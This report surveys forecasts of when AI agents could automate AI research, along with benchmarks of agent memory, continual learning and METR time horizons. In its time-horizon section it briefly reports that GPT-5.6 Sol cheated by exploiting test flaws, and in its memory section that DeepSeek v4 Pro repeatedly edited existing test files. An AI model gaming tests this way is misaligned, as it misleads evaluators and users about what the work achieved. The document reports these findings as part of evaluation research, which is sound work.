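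The fourth row reflects a definition Cotra had used earlier in the year, under which AI R&D would be fully automated if firing the leading company's whole technical staff slowed progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. Cotra calls the 25% threshold arbitrary. Moving it to 10% or 50% would change the forecast date even if forecasters agreed about what agents can do.

In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI research had probably not reached even adequacy. If giant teams of agents replaced everyone, she expected them to get catastrophically stuck and progress to stop within weeks. Slow or clumsy work would still produce some progress, so for it to stop completely, the agents would have to hit problems they couldn't solve without a person, such as a fault they failed to notice or a research direction they wouldn't abandon.

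Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years later, but she was far from certain and wouldn't have been very surprised to learn that adequacy had already arrived. Agents could already run for a long time, direct sub-agents and leave notes for each other. She thought tens of thousands of them, writing very bad code for years, might eventually advance AI research a little.

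Nobody is likely to observe adequacy when it happens, because no company would hand its research to agents that could only just do it. Evaluators could come closer to observing it by having agents run a small research programme without any help for several weeks and recording what first stops them. This would test a team more directly than task ratings do, although a small programme leaves out much of what a company does.

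### Replacing coders and researchers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets milestones for coding and for the rest of AI research. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, 2025) started with a demanding one, the **superhuman coder**. A company reaches this milestone when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 engineers would have 6,000 agents, which together could do the coding of 180,000 copies of its best engineer. The definition excludes thinking of experiments and deciding which matter most.

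In December 2025, the AI Futures Project switched its main coding milestone to a less demanding one, the **Automated Coder**. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this as an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. Using 5% of the project's computing power, the AI must be as productive on its own as the human coders would be without AI. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described the same milestone as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. That description is close to Cotra's parity, but it covers only coding.

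A **Superhuman AI Researcher** must automate the rest of AI R&D as well. In the 2025 model, it must qualify as an Automated Coder and match the research taste of a staff whose members are all as good as the best researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it as roughly the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This standard is stricter than Cotra's parity, which compares AI with the researchers a company actually has.

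#### From benchmark success to the real job

*Timelines Forecast* also lists the gaps that could remain between solving a benchmark and being a superhuman coder. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. People get up to eight hours per task, and the forecast treats the benchmark as solved once an agent beats about 95% of human attempts. The project's later models no longer add up the gaps one by one, so the version below, which includes edits up to December 2025, remains the most detailed.

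Each gap generally includes the demands of the previous ones. The numbers are median estimates by Eli Lifland and by professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch, measured in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

| Gap | What the agent has to manage | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long software projects, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 11 |
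| Feedback loops | The same work with no tests supplied and only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that have to work together | 1.4 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The exact projects that leading AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 14.7 |

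The forecasters disagreed most about feedback. FutureSearch thought that learning to work without supplied tests would take longer than reaching a month-long time horizon, while Lifland thought it would take a third as long. This gap depends most clearly on self-monitoring, since an agent without tests has to find its own evidence that its work is right. The forecasters were very uncertain about it, and Lifland's 80% range ran from 0.8 to 45 months.

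The forecasters made this estimate indirectly, from how much worse an agent did on RE-Bench when it could not make several attempts and submit the one with the best score. Choosing among attempts by score gives the agent useful feedback, but working without it is much easier than working from a vague request and having to decide what would count as success.

The months count from when an agent solves RE-Bench and assume the 2024 rate of progress, so they don't show how much time remains today. Anthropic's account of Claude solving vaguely specified engineering problems suggests that the feedback gap has narrowed, at least in engineering. The list is still useful because scores can rise on a benchmark that doesn't test most of the gaps it covers.

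#### Why the forecasters looked beyond time horizons

The group first used METR's time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive, but in August 2026 it described two serious weaknesses in that method. Its members didn't know how long a time horizon an AI would need to replace a coding staff, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also disagreed about whether time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, an assumption that can greatly change the predicted date.

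They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. On these estimates, the Automated Coder would arrive 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)), or about 21, months later, in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which they derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, it would take about 15 months.

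Uplift is more clearly linked to the job than time horizon is, but it doesn't identify what agents lack. Engineers could work faster because agents write better code or need less help, and a single uplift figure doesn't show which.

The 2025 model tracks research taste for the step from coder to researcher. Better coding helps less and less as computing power limits how many experiments can run, so further progress depends on making each experiment more informative.

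Kokotajlo named continual learning and data efficiency (the ability to learn from few examples) as two especially plausible limits of current AI. He doubted that either had to reach human level before AI R&D could accelerate dramatically. Agents might compensate by keeping huge file systems, pooling experience across thousands of copies and regularly updating the model's weights. If so, weak continual learning would not be a bottleneck for AI research.

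The forecasts have moved quickly. In August 2026, the forecasters' median dates for an Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. By November, every forecaster in the newer update expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, mostly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. These predictions are not direct evidence that agents have acquired research taste.

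### Thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies also set thresholds in their safety policies at which they consider stronger precautions necessary. Anthropic's threshold for AI R&D is based on how much AI accelerates progress, so it applies to the whole research process and doesn't require any particular skill, such as planning or memory.

Deciding whether a company has crossed such a threshold is hard even with access to its internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July 2026 models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

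METR published this review on November 5. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration.

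Counting expected progress makes sense because an early threshold gives a company time to prepare. But meeting such a threshold doesn't show that current agents can do research alone, because Anthropic could expect a large acceleration while people still chose every research direction.

Thresholds for other risks can also affect AI research. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It restricted Astra to more secure research environments, and the computing power that Astra-class models used in the affected training work fell by 59.2% the following week. Other models made up about 85% of that drop. The restriction now limited Astra's use in this work, though the model's abilities hadn't changed.

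### What each step still requires

The table compares the later steps on each scale. Most definitions describe results without naming the abilities they require, so several entries in the last column are inferences.

| Scale | What it rates | Step | What the step requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Single tasks | AL4 | Planning a task and carrying it through |
| Epoch AI | Single tasks | AL5 | Self-monitoring that can replace a supervisor |
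| Anthropic's progression | Kinds of task | Designing the approach | Planning, and coping with a vague request |
| Anthropic's progression | Kinds of task | Choosing the problem | Research judgement |
| OpenAI | A job | Research intern | Doing well-defined tasks that take a person up to a few days |
| OpenAI | A job | Automated AI researcher | Research judgement, with less human direction |
| AI Futures Project | A job | Automated Coder | Long projects, large codebases and working without supplied tests |
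| AI Futures Project | A job | Superhuman coder | The same abilities at much lower cost and higher speed |
| AI Futures Project | The whole research process | Superhuman AI Researcher | Research taste equal to that of the best people |
| Cotra | The whole research process | Adequacy | Recovering from every serious problem without a person |
| Cotra | The whole research process | Parity | Contributing more than people do overall, even with some weak areas |
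| Cotra | The whole research process | Supremacy | No remaining weakness that makes human help worth its cost |
| Anthropic's safety policy | The whole research process | Threshold for accelerated progress | Faster progress, observed or expected, from any mix of abilities |

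## Memory and learning from experience

Daniel Kokotajlo doubts that agents have to learn on the job as well as people do before AI research can accelerate dramatically. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that agents can't replace employees in ordinary office work until they learn this way. Much of the disagreement is about what an agent can accomplish by storing what it learns outside its model.

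### Five ways to carry information forward

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, represents learning from an experience as a change from (θ, *s*) to (θ′, *s*′), where θ is the model's weights and *s* is what the scaffold stores outside them. In ordinary use, only *s* changes.

The simplest option is to keep the whole record in a longer context window. Nothing is lost until the window fills or the session ends, but models use very long records less well. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 40 programming tasks in one session. With a window of a million tokens instead of 200,000, the agents kept far more of their history, but all three models tested solved fewer tasks.

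A scaffold can instead compress the record into a summary. In the imagined week of work, the summary might record that the faster number format failed, but not that training collapsed only after several thousand steps. A short test on Thursday would then make the format look safe. In a real case Patel describes, Claude Code often reversed an optimization he had worked out with it because the summary left out the reason for it.

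Notes and searchable stores can hold far more than any context window, but the agent may fail to record information, find it again or act on it.

An agent can also save a program or procedure to reuse, called a skill. This preserves the method but can hide its assumptions. One agent that Froger and colleagues studied wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. It kept the script for later tasks, where it would miss every contact after the 130th. Runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked whether they had fetched everything. The comparison is observational, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

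Updating the weights changes the model itself, so the agent can use what it learned without looking it up, and it might acquire skills that are hard to put into words. But the same weights support everything else the model does, so training on new material can damage old skills. A mistaken lesson is also harder to find and delete in the weights than in written notes.

### Patel's argument and the reply

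Patel spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast to rewrite transcripts, pick out clips and help with essays. He rated the results 5 out of 10, even though these were short text tasks that should have suited the models. The bigger problem was that the models didn't improve with practice. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked, but with a model he could only keep adjusting the instructions.

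He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes became. In his view, people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and get more efficient with practice. A worker who can't do this cannot replace one who can, even with a head start. If an agent scores 70 out of 100 at a job and stays there, a new employee who starts at 50 and gains 5 points a month will catch up after four months and then pull ahead.

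Patel therefore expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear if AI progress stopped in 2025. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, had told him that AI would automate white-collar tasks within five years even then, because companies could easily collect training data on each task. In December 2025 he criticized this approach, arguing that training models in each skill beforehand is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't (quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*). His argument leaves out a middle case, in which learning on the job improves slowly and advance training stays useful in the meantime.

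Notes and long contexts may still be enough. Patel himself noticed that a model's suggestions for an essay improved after he rejected its paragraph and showed it his own version. The weights hadn't changed, so text in the context window was enough to teach the model his preferences for that session. Saving the right text might let it retain such lessons for months. Learning the saxophone from notes is also an especially hard case, but much of what a new bookkeeper learns, such as which supplier always invoices late, is easy to write down.

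Patel expects text summaries to be brittle mainly outside software engineering, because software work is so text-based. If he is right, poor learning on the job should hold back AI research less than it holds back video editing.

A recent result gives some support to each side. ARC-AGI-3 places an agent in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it carried forward notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, when the scaffold preserved its earlier reasoning and compressed long conversations. The model's own notes evidently left out much of what it needed, but the scaffold could preserve that information without changing the model's weights.

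A company could test the two views by giving the same new assignments to four workers: a fresh agent, an identical agent with six months of files from the job, a new employee, and an employee with six months' experience. If the files improved the agent's work about as much as experience improved the employee's, notes would be enough. If the files helped for the first week and then stopped, while the employee kept improving, Patel would be right. Adding a fifth worker, an agent whose weights had been trained on the same six months, would show whether training supplies what the files lack.

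### An agent with a past against a fresh copy

Several benchmarks make this comparison on a small scale. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in six fields, including sales forecasting, programming and poker. Each field has a pattern that an agent can discover only by working through the problems. In one field, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table and column names, and scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the tables are renamed, so some of what the agent has learned becomes outdated.

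The benchmark measures gain, the share of the possible improvement that experience delivers:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

For example, an agent that scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system tested gained 25.4%.

| Model | Full history in context | Notepad | Other systems |
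|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | None tested |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. The table only partly supports this, since Gemini did slightly better with a notepad and GPT-5.4 did equally well with Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the most relevant ones. The sequences also contain only tens of problems, which favours keeping everything.

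The best system clearly learned from experience in sales forecasting and in mapping radio signals, but hardly at all in programming, poker or disease studies. Systems often failed by forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback.

These problems are designed so that memory helps, which may not be true of ordinary work. Froger and colleagues ran existing programming and personal-assistant tasks both in fresh sessions and as part of long ones. None of the three models they tested with a 200,000-token window was much more accurate in the long sessions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points of their fresh-session success rates on average, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points.

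It did save effort. All three models wrote 20% to 60% less text per task, although they had longer histories to process. In programming, they looked at fewer files before making changes. This went badly for DeepSeek, which made broad edits early and changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 in fresh sessions. Results also became less consistent. GPT-5.4's average on the programming tasks barely changed, but the share it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

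The clearest recent sign of learning comes from Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game. The part tested has up to 21 objectives, and an expert human scored 20. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* found no improvement over 30 playthroughs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three.

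The weights stayed fixed, so these gains had to come through notes and summaries. Epoch AI observed that more capable models took better notes. In July, an outside audit had found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it wanted to measure whether agents would do so on their own.

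Patel predicted in December 2025 that continual learning would arrive gradually, with human-level ability taking perhaps another five to ten years. The gains between July and October fit a gradual arrival, but they are weak evidence of when human-level ability will come, since learning a board game is much simpler than learning a job.

*Continual Learning Exam* covers far more kinds of work, but its scores are harder to interpret. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and later levels draw on earlier ones. Agents can revise once after feedback, but failing a level ends the task. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of levels and finished 23.3% of tasks.

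These low figures don't necessarily mean that it learned poorly. An agent that learned nothing and had a fixed 75% chance of passing each level would clear 46% of levels and finish 24% of tasks. Later levels have more requirements, so an agent could also be learning even if its pass rate stays steady. The benchmark paper describes a comparison that would settle this, with an agent reset before every task, but that comparison wasn't run. The choice of scaffold also affected results, with six models all doing better in Hermes-Agent than in OpenClaw, by 11.4 points on average.

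### From stored facts to better decisions

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agent memory on customer support, computer operations and personal assistance tasks. The agent learns a fact in one session, such as an agreed refund, and needs it in a later one. Without memory, the success rate was 0%, because the tasks were designed to require it. With memory, the success rate was 55% to 100% on the easiest tasks.

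The methods differed more when a fact changed between sessions. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini completed the task in those cases, with the range across the three fields.

| Memory method | Success when a fact had changed |
|---|---|
| Replay of every earlier session | 95–100% |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 70–100% |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 75–100% |
| Search for passages with similar meaning | 35–70% |
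| Fact store combined with search | 50–80% |

Search did badly because it returned a customer's old and new address together, with nothing to show which was newer. Adding search to the fact store reintroduced the outdated values. Replay avoided this problem, but the best-value method in each field delivered about three to four times as much improvement per dollar.

The agent sometimes failed to use the right fact even after finding it. Search returned the current value in 55 cases, and the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. A human check showed that the automatic scoring missed some cases where the agent had used the value, so the true share is probably higher. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, an old, small model, but a smaller test with Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same general pattern. In *Know It, Act on It* (2026), an agent could recall that a user had a pollen allergy but ignored it when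 planning a spring outing.

One remedy is to have a second agent issue reminders. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), an agent that kept a memory bank and decided when to intervene improved a customer-service agent's results in all three areas tested. Reminders from an agent without a memory bank were less reliable and made results for airline customers worse.

Extra memory doesn't help an agent that already has the information it needs. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) added a record of earlier findings to two security-testing agents. Neither agent got better results, and the older one spent 2.9 times as long reasoning in each cycle. In the stalled runs the researchers reviewed, the older agent had relevant findings but failed to choose a promising option and commit to it.

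Each condition had only one to five trials. The newer agent's runs with added memory were also too short for the agent to lose track of earlier findings, so the study can't rule out that added memory would help in longer runs. It does show that an agent can stall without losing track of what it has found.

### Learning by updating the weights

If notes can't hold everything, an agent could train on its own work. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated this with two very small models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters). Each model did 30 shopping or customer-service tasks a day. Each night, the system trained a small set of added weights on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, some covering a simulated year.

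The results depended heavily on the judge. Models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. A separate judge that read users' reactions did better if it first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. In the shopping tasks, this judge kept four of five models close to the performance of those trained on the true outcomes for the first two weeks. By day 60 they had fallen to the level of the self-judging models, apparently because they had too few good lessons to learn from.

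In customer service, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed the task. They often thanked it anyway, and 80% of the attempts accepted for training were failures. Across 97 two-week lives in the shopping tasks, final results tended to be worse when a higher share of the lessons were failures (rank correlation −0.81). A frontier model would presumably judge its work better than these tiny models did, but would face the same problem whenever users couldn't see its mistakes.

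Learning new information can make a model forget what it already knew, even when the new information is correct. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a model that received four batches of 500 facts, one after another. After the last batch, its recall of the first had fallen to 31% of its original level. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. According to *Thomson* (2026), large models usually lose particular abilities gradually, which is much harder to detect. A company that updated its agents every night might therefore not notice the damage for some time.

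A separate trainable memory may avoid some of this damage. *RPMem* (2026) carries a learned memory from session to session. On a test of remembering user information, it raised accuracy across five models by 6 to 20 points compared with giving the model either no history or all of it, whichever worked better.

Developers can also train a model before release to handle its own history better. Froger and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on assistant tasks that followed a long earlier session, then tested it on programming, which this training had not included. The model scored 6.0 points lower in one long session than in fresh sessions, while a model trained on single tasks scored 21.9 points lower. Agents may therefore struggle with long histories partly because their training resets them after every task.

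### Hours of testing and months of work

Most of these tests are short compared with a job. An experienced person needs two to four hours for one playthrough of the Earthborne Rangers segment, so ten playthroughs take 20 to 40 hours. Claude Opus 5 spent about half an hour on each task in *Continual Learning Exam*, and Mishra and Mishra's sequences had about five sessions each. Patel's own test compares AI with a human video editor who has been in the job for six months, or roughly 1,000 working hours. He gave even odds that AI would match that editor by 2032.

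Short tests can't show whether an agent's notes would still help after 1,000 hours. The notes might keep gaining useful detail or fill with contradictions that nobody corrects. Epoch AI extended its test from 10 to 18 playthroughs and found little benefit. It dropped the longer runs in September 2026, before it reported the October gains, so it is unclear whether the newest models would keep improving in longer runs.

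Kongsilp's simulated year is the main exception, but it used tiny models and repeated the same kinds of task every day. Many tests also give an agent quick feedback on each attempt, whereas a video editor may wait weeks for audience figures, which depend on the guest, topic and title as well as the editing.

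## Planning and the build-up of errors on long tasks

An agent can remember everything it needs and still fail a long task because it planned badly or got one of several hundred steps wrong. METR's time horizons are the main evidence on how success falls as tasks get longer. They combine both kinds of failure in a single number, but other experiments have tried to separate them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

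METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to speed up a trading tool by rewriting it for graphics processors, and one 30-hour task is to fix the steering of a robot whose wheels slip (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

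For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work with the same instructions as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the rest, it relies on estimates. METR says these professionals have about five years' experience on average but don't know the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Each agent attempts every task about six to eight times, and METR counts each attempt as a pass or a fail.

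Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the task length, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate of *h* was 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's analysis implies an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. Both horizons depend on the same two fitted numbers, so the 80% figure isn't an independent measurement.

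### The trend and the end of the scale

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228. The doubling time for the whole period stayed the same, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

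| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Wide |

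The first four rows are estimates from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The intervals widen because METR needs tasks that an agent fails to locate the agent's limit, and it was running out of such tasks for the best agents. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 8 hours or about 20 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) also found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated by exploiting flaws in the test.

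METR released a harder task set in November 2026. In the accompanying post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In April, Lee had calculated that a doubling every six or seven months would bring 40-hour tasks within reach in 2027.

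Timing people on still longer tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers can spare the month it would take.

Some doublings on this scale are harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the results of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period of rapid doubling could partly reflect models passing through an easy part of the scale.

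### Why small error rates matter so much

The simplest model of failure on long tasks treats a task as a chain of steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the whole task, then the agent completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*.

At 99% accuracy per step, an agent would complete 100 steps about 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. To find the number of steps it completes with probability *s*, we set *p*^*n* = *s* and take logarithms:

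*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

If steps succeed independently and any error fails the task, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the achievable task ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

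Repairing mistakes has the same effect as avoiding them. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but catches and fixes 90% of those errors before they do damage, only 0.1% of steps cause the task to fail, and its horizon is again 693 steps. Better self-monitoring can therefore let an agent complete longer tasks even if it makes just as many mistakes. The original METR paper attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, helped by better reasoning and tool use.

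Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaces steps with time. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

success rate = (1/2)^(*t* / *h*)

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing each day's tasks, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both days' tasks.

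### Testing the half-life

Ord's model predicts that every agent's 80% horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. Anyone can check this against METR's figures.

The table compares this with three models. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR's figures for GPT-5 appear in a forum post by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. Both pairs come from the original task set, so GPT-5's horizon is shorter here than in the earlier table.

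| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | About 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.10 |

For Opus 4.6, a constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 3 hours 51 minutes, more than three times the reported figure. Ord considered the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough, given the noise in the data, but the gap for Opus 4.6 is harder to dismiss as noise.

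Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from how METR fits its curve. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the fitting procedure can account for these failures only by flattening the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. METR tested this by counting every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results were strictly better.

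The apparent decline in the ratio from model to model may also not be real. METR best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks when it used one slope for all models. With that slope, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 35 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. This is still well below 0.32, so the constant rate fits poorly even without the distortion.

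#### Uneven difficulty

Two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. If half the tasks at every length were hard, with a half-life of 2 hours, and half were easy, with a half-life of 40 hours, each task would have a constant failure rate, as Ord proposed. Yet the average success rate would fall to 80% at about 1 hour 20 minutes and to 50% at about 6 hours 30 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The average would fall quickly at first because of failures on the hard tasks, then more slowly because the agent would keep succeeding on most of the easy ones.

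METR's repeated attempts show that this unevenness is real. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon, six attempts would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of tasks. In fact, they did so on about two thirds.

Under the pure compounding model, an agent fails a long task because it eventually makes a chance error, and the remedy is to make every step more reliable. But if many tasks contain a step that a particular agent can't do, it will fail those tasks however reliable it is on the other steps. Some failures that look like a build-up of errors would then be due to a gap in knowledge or skill.

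#### A failure rate that falls

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible model to METR's data, in which the failure rate can change during a task. In terms of the 50% horizon, it can be written as:

success rate = (1/2)^((*t* / *h*)^*k*)

When *k* = 1, this is Ord's half-life. A *k* below 1 means an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Gus Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people.

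In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that this analysis had probably refuted the constant hazard rate, and put *k* at about 0.6 for most agents. A declining rate makes agents look better on long tasks and worse on short ones than a constant rate does.

| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Success at a constant rate | Success with *k* = 0.6 |
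|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% |
| One quarter | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as long | 25% | 35% |
| Four times as long | 6% | 20% |

A *k* of 0.6 predicts a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons, which is much closer to METR's figures, but it doesn't explain why the failure rate falls. Agents might make fewer fatal mistakes once they have understood a task, or the hard tasks might have ended most of the failing attempts early. Ord warned in 2025 that a mixture of different constant failure rates would look just like a single falling rate. METR's human results also combine workers of different ability, so the lower human *k* can't establish that people recover better from their mistakes than agents do.

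Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord estimates that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only one twentieth as long. METR thinks that measuring the 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, more than its whole 2026 set contained. So nobody knows how long a task an agent can do with the reliability that a lot of unsupervised work requires.

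### Carrying out a plan someone else made

Sinha and colleagues separated execution from planning by giving models the complete plan. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the experimenters named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge.

Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. When they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although the smaller ones could already do each step.

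Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant *p*. The drop could have been caused by the growing length of the context or by the model's own wrong answers accumulating in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a set that was either all correct or contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

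Even with a fully correct history, smaller models became somewhat less accurate as the task got longer, so length alone did some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. But the more errors the history contained, the more errors all of these models made, and greater size didn't prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning. A likely explanation is that models learn in training to continue a text in the way it has been going, and the most natural way to continue a text full of mistakes is with another mistake.

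Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large models that answered directly managed no more than six.

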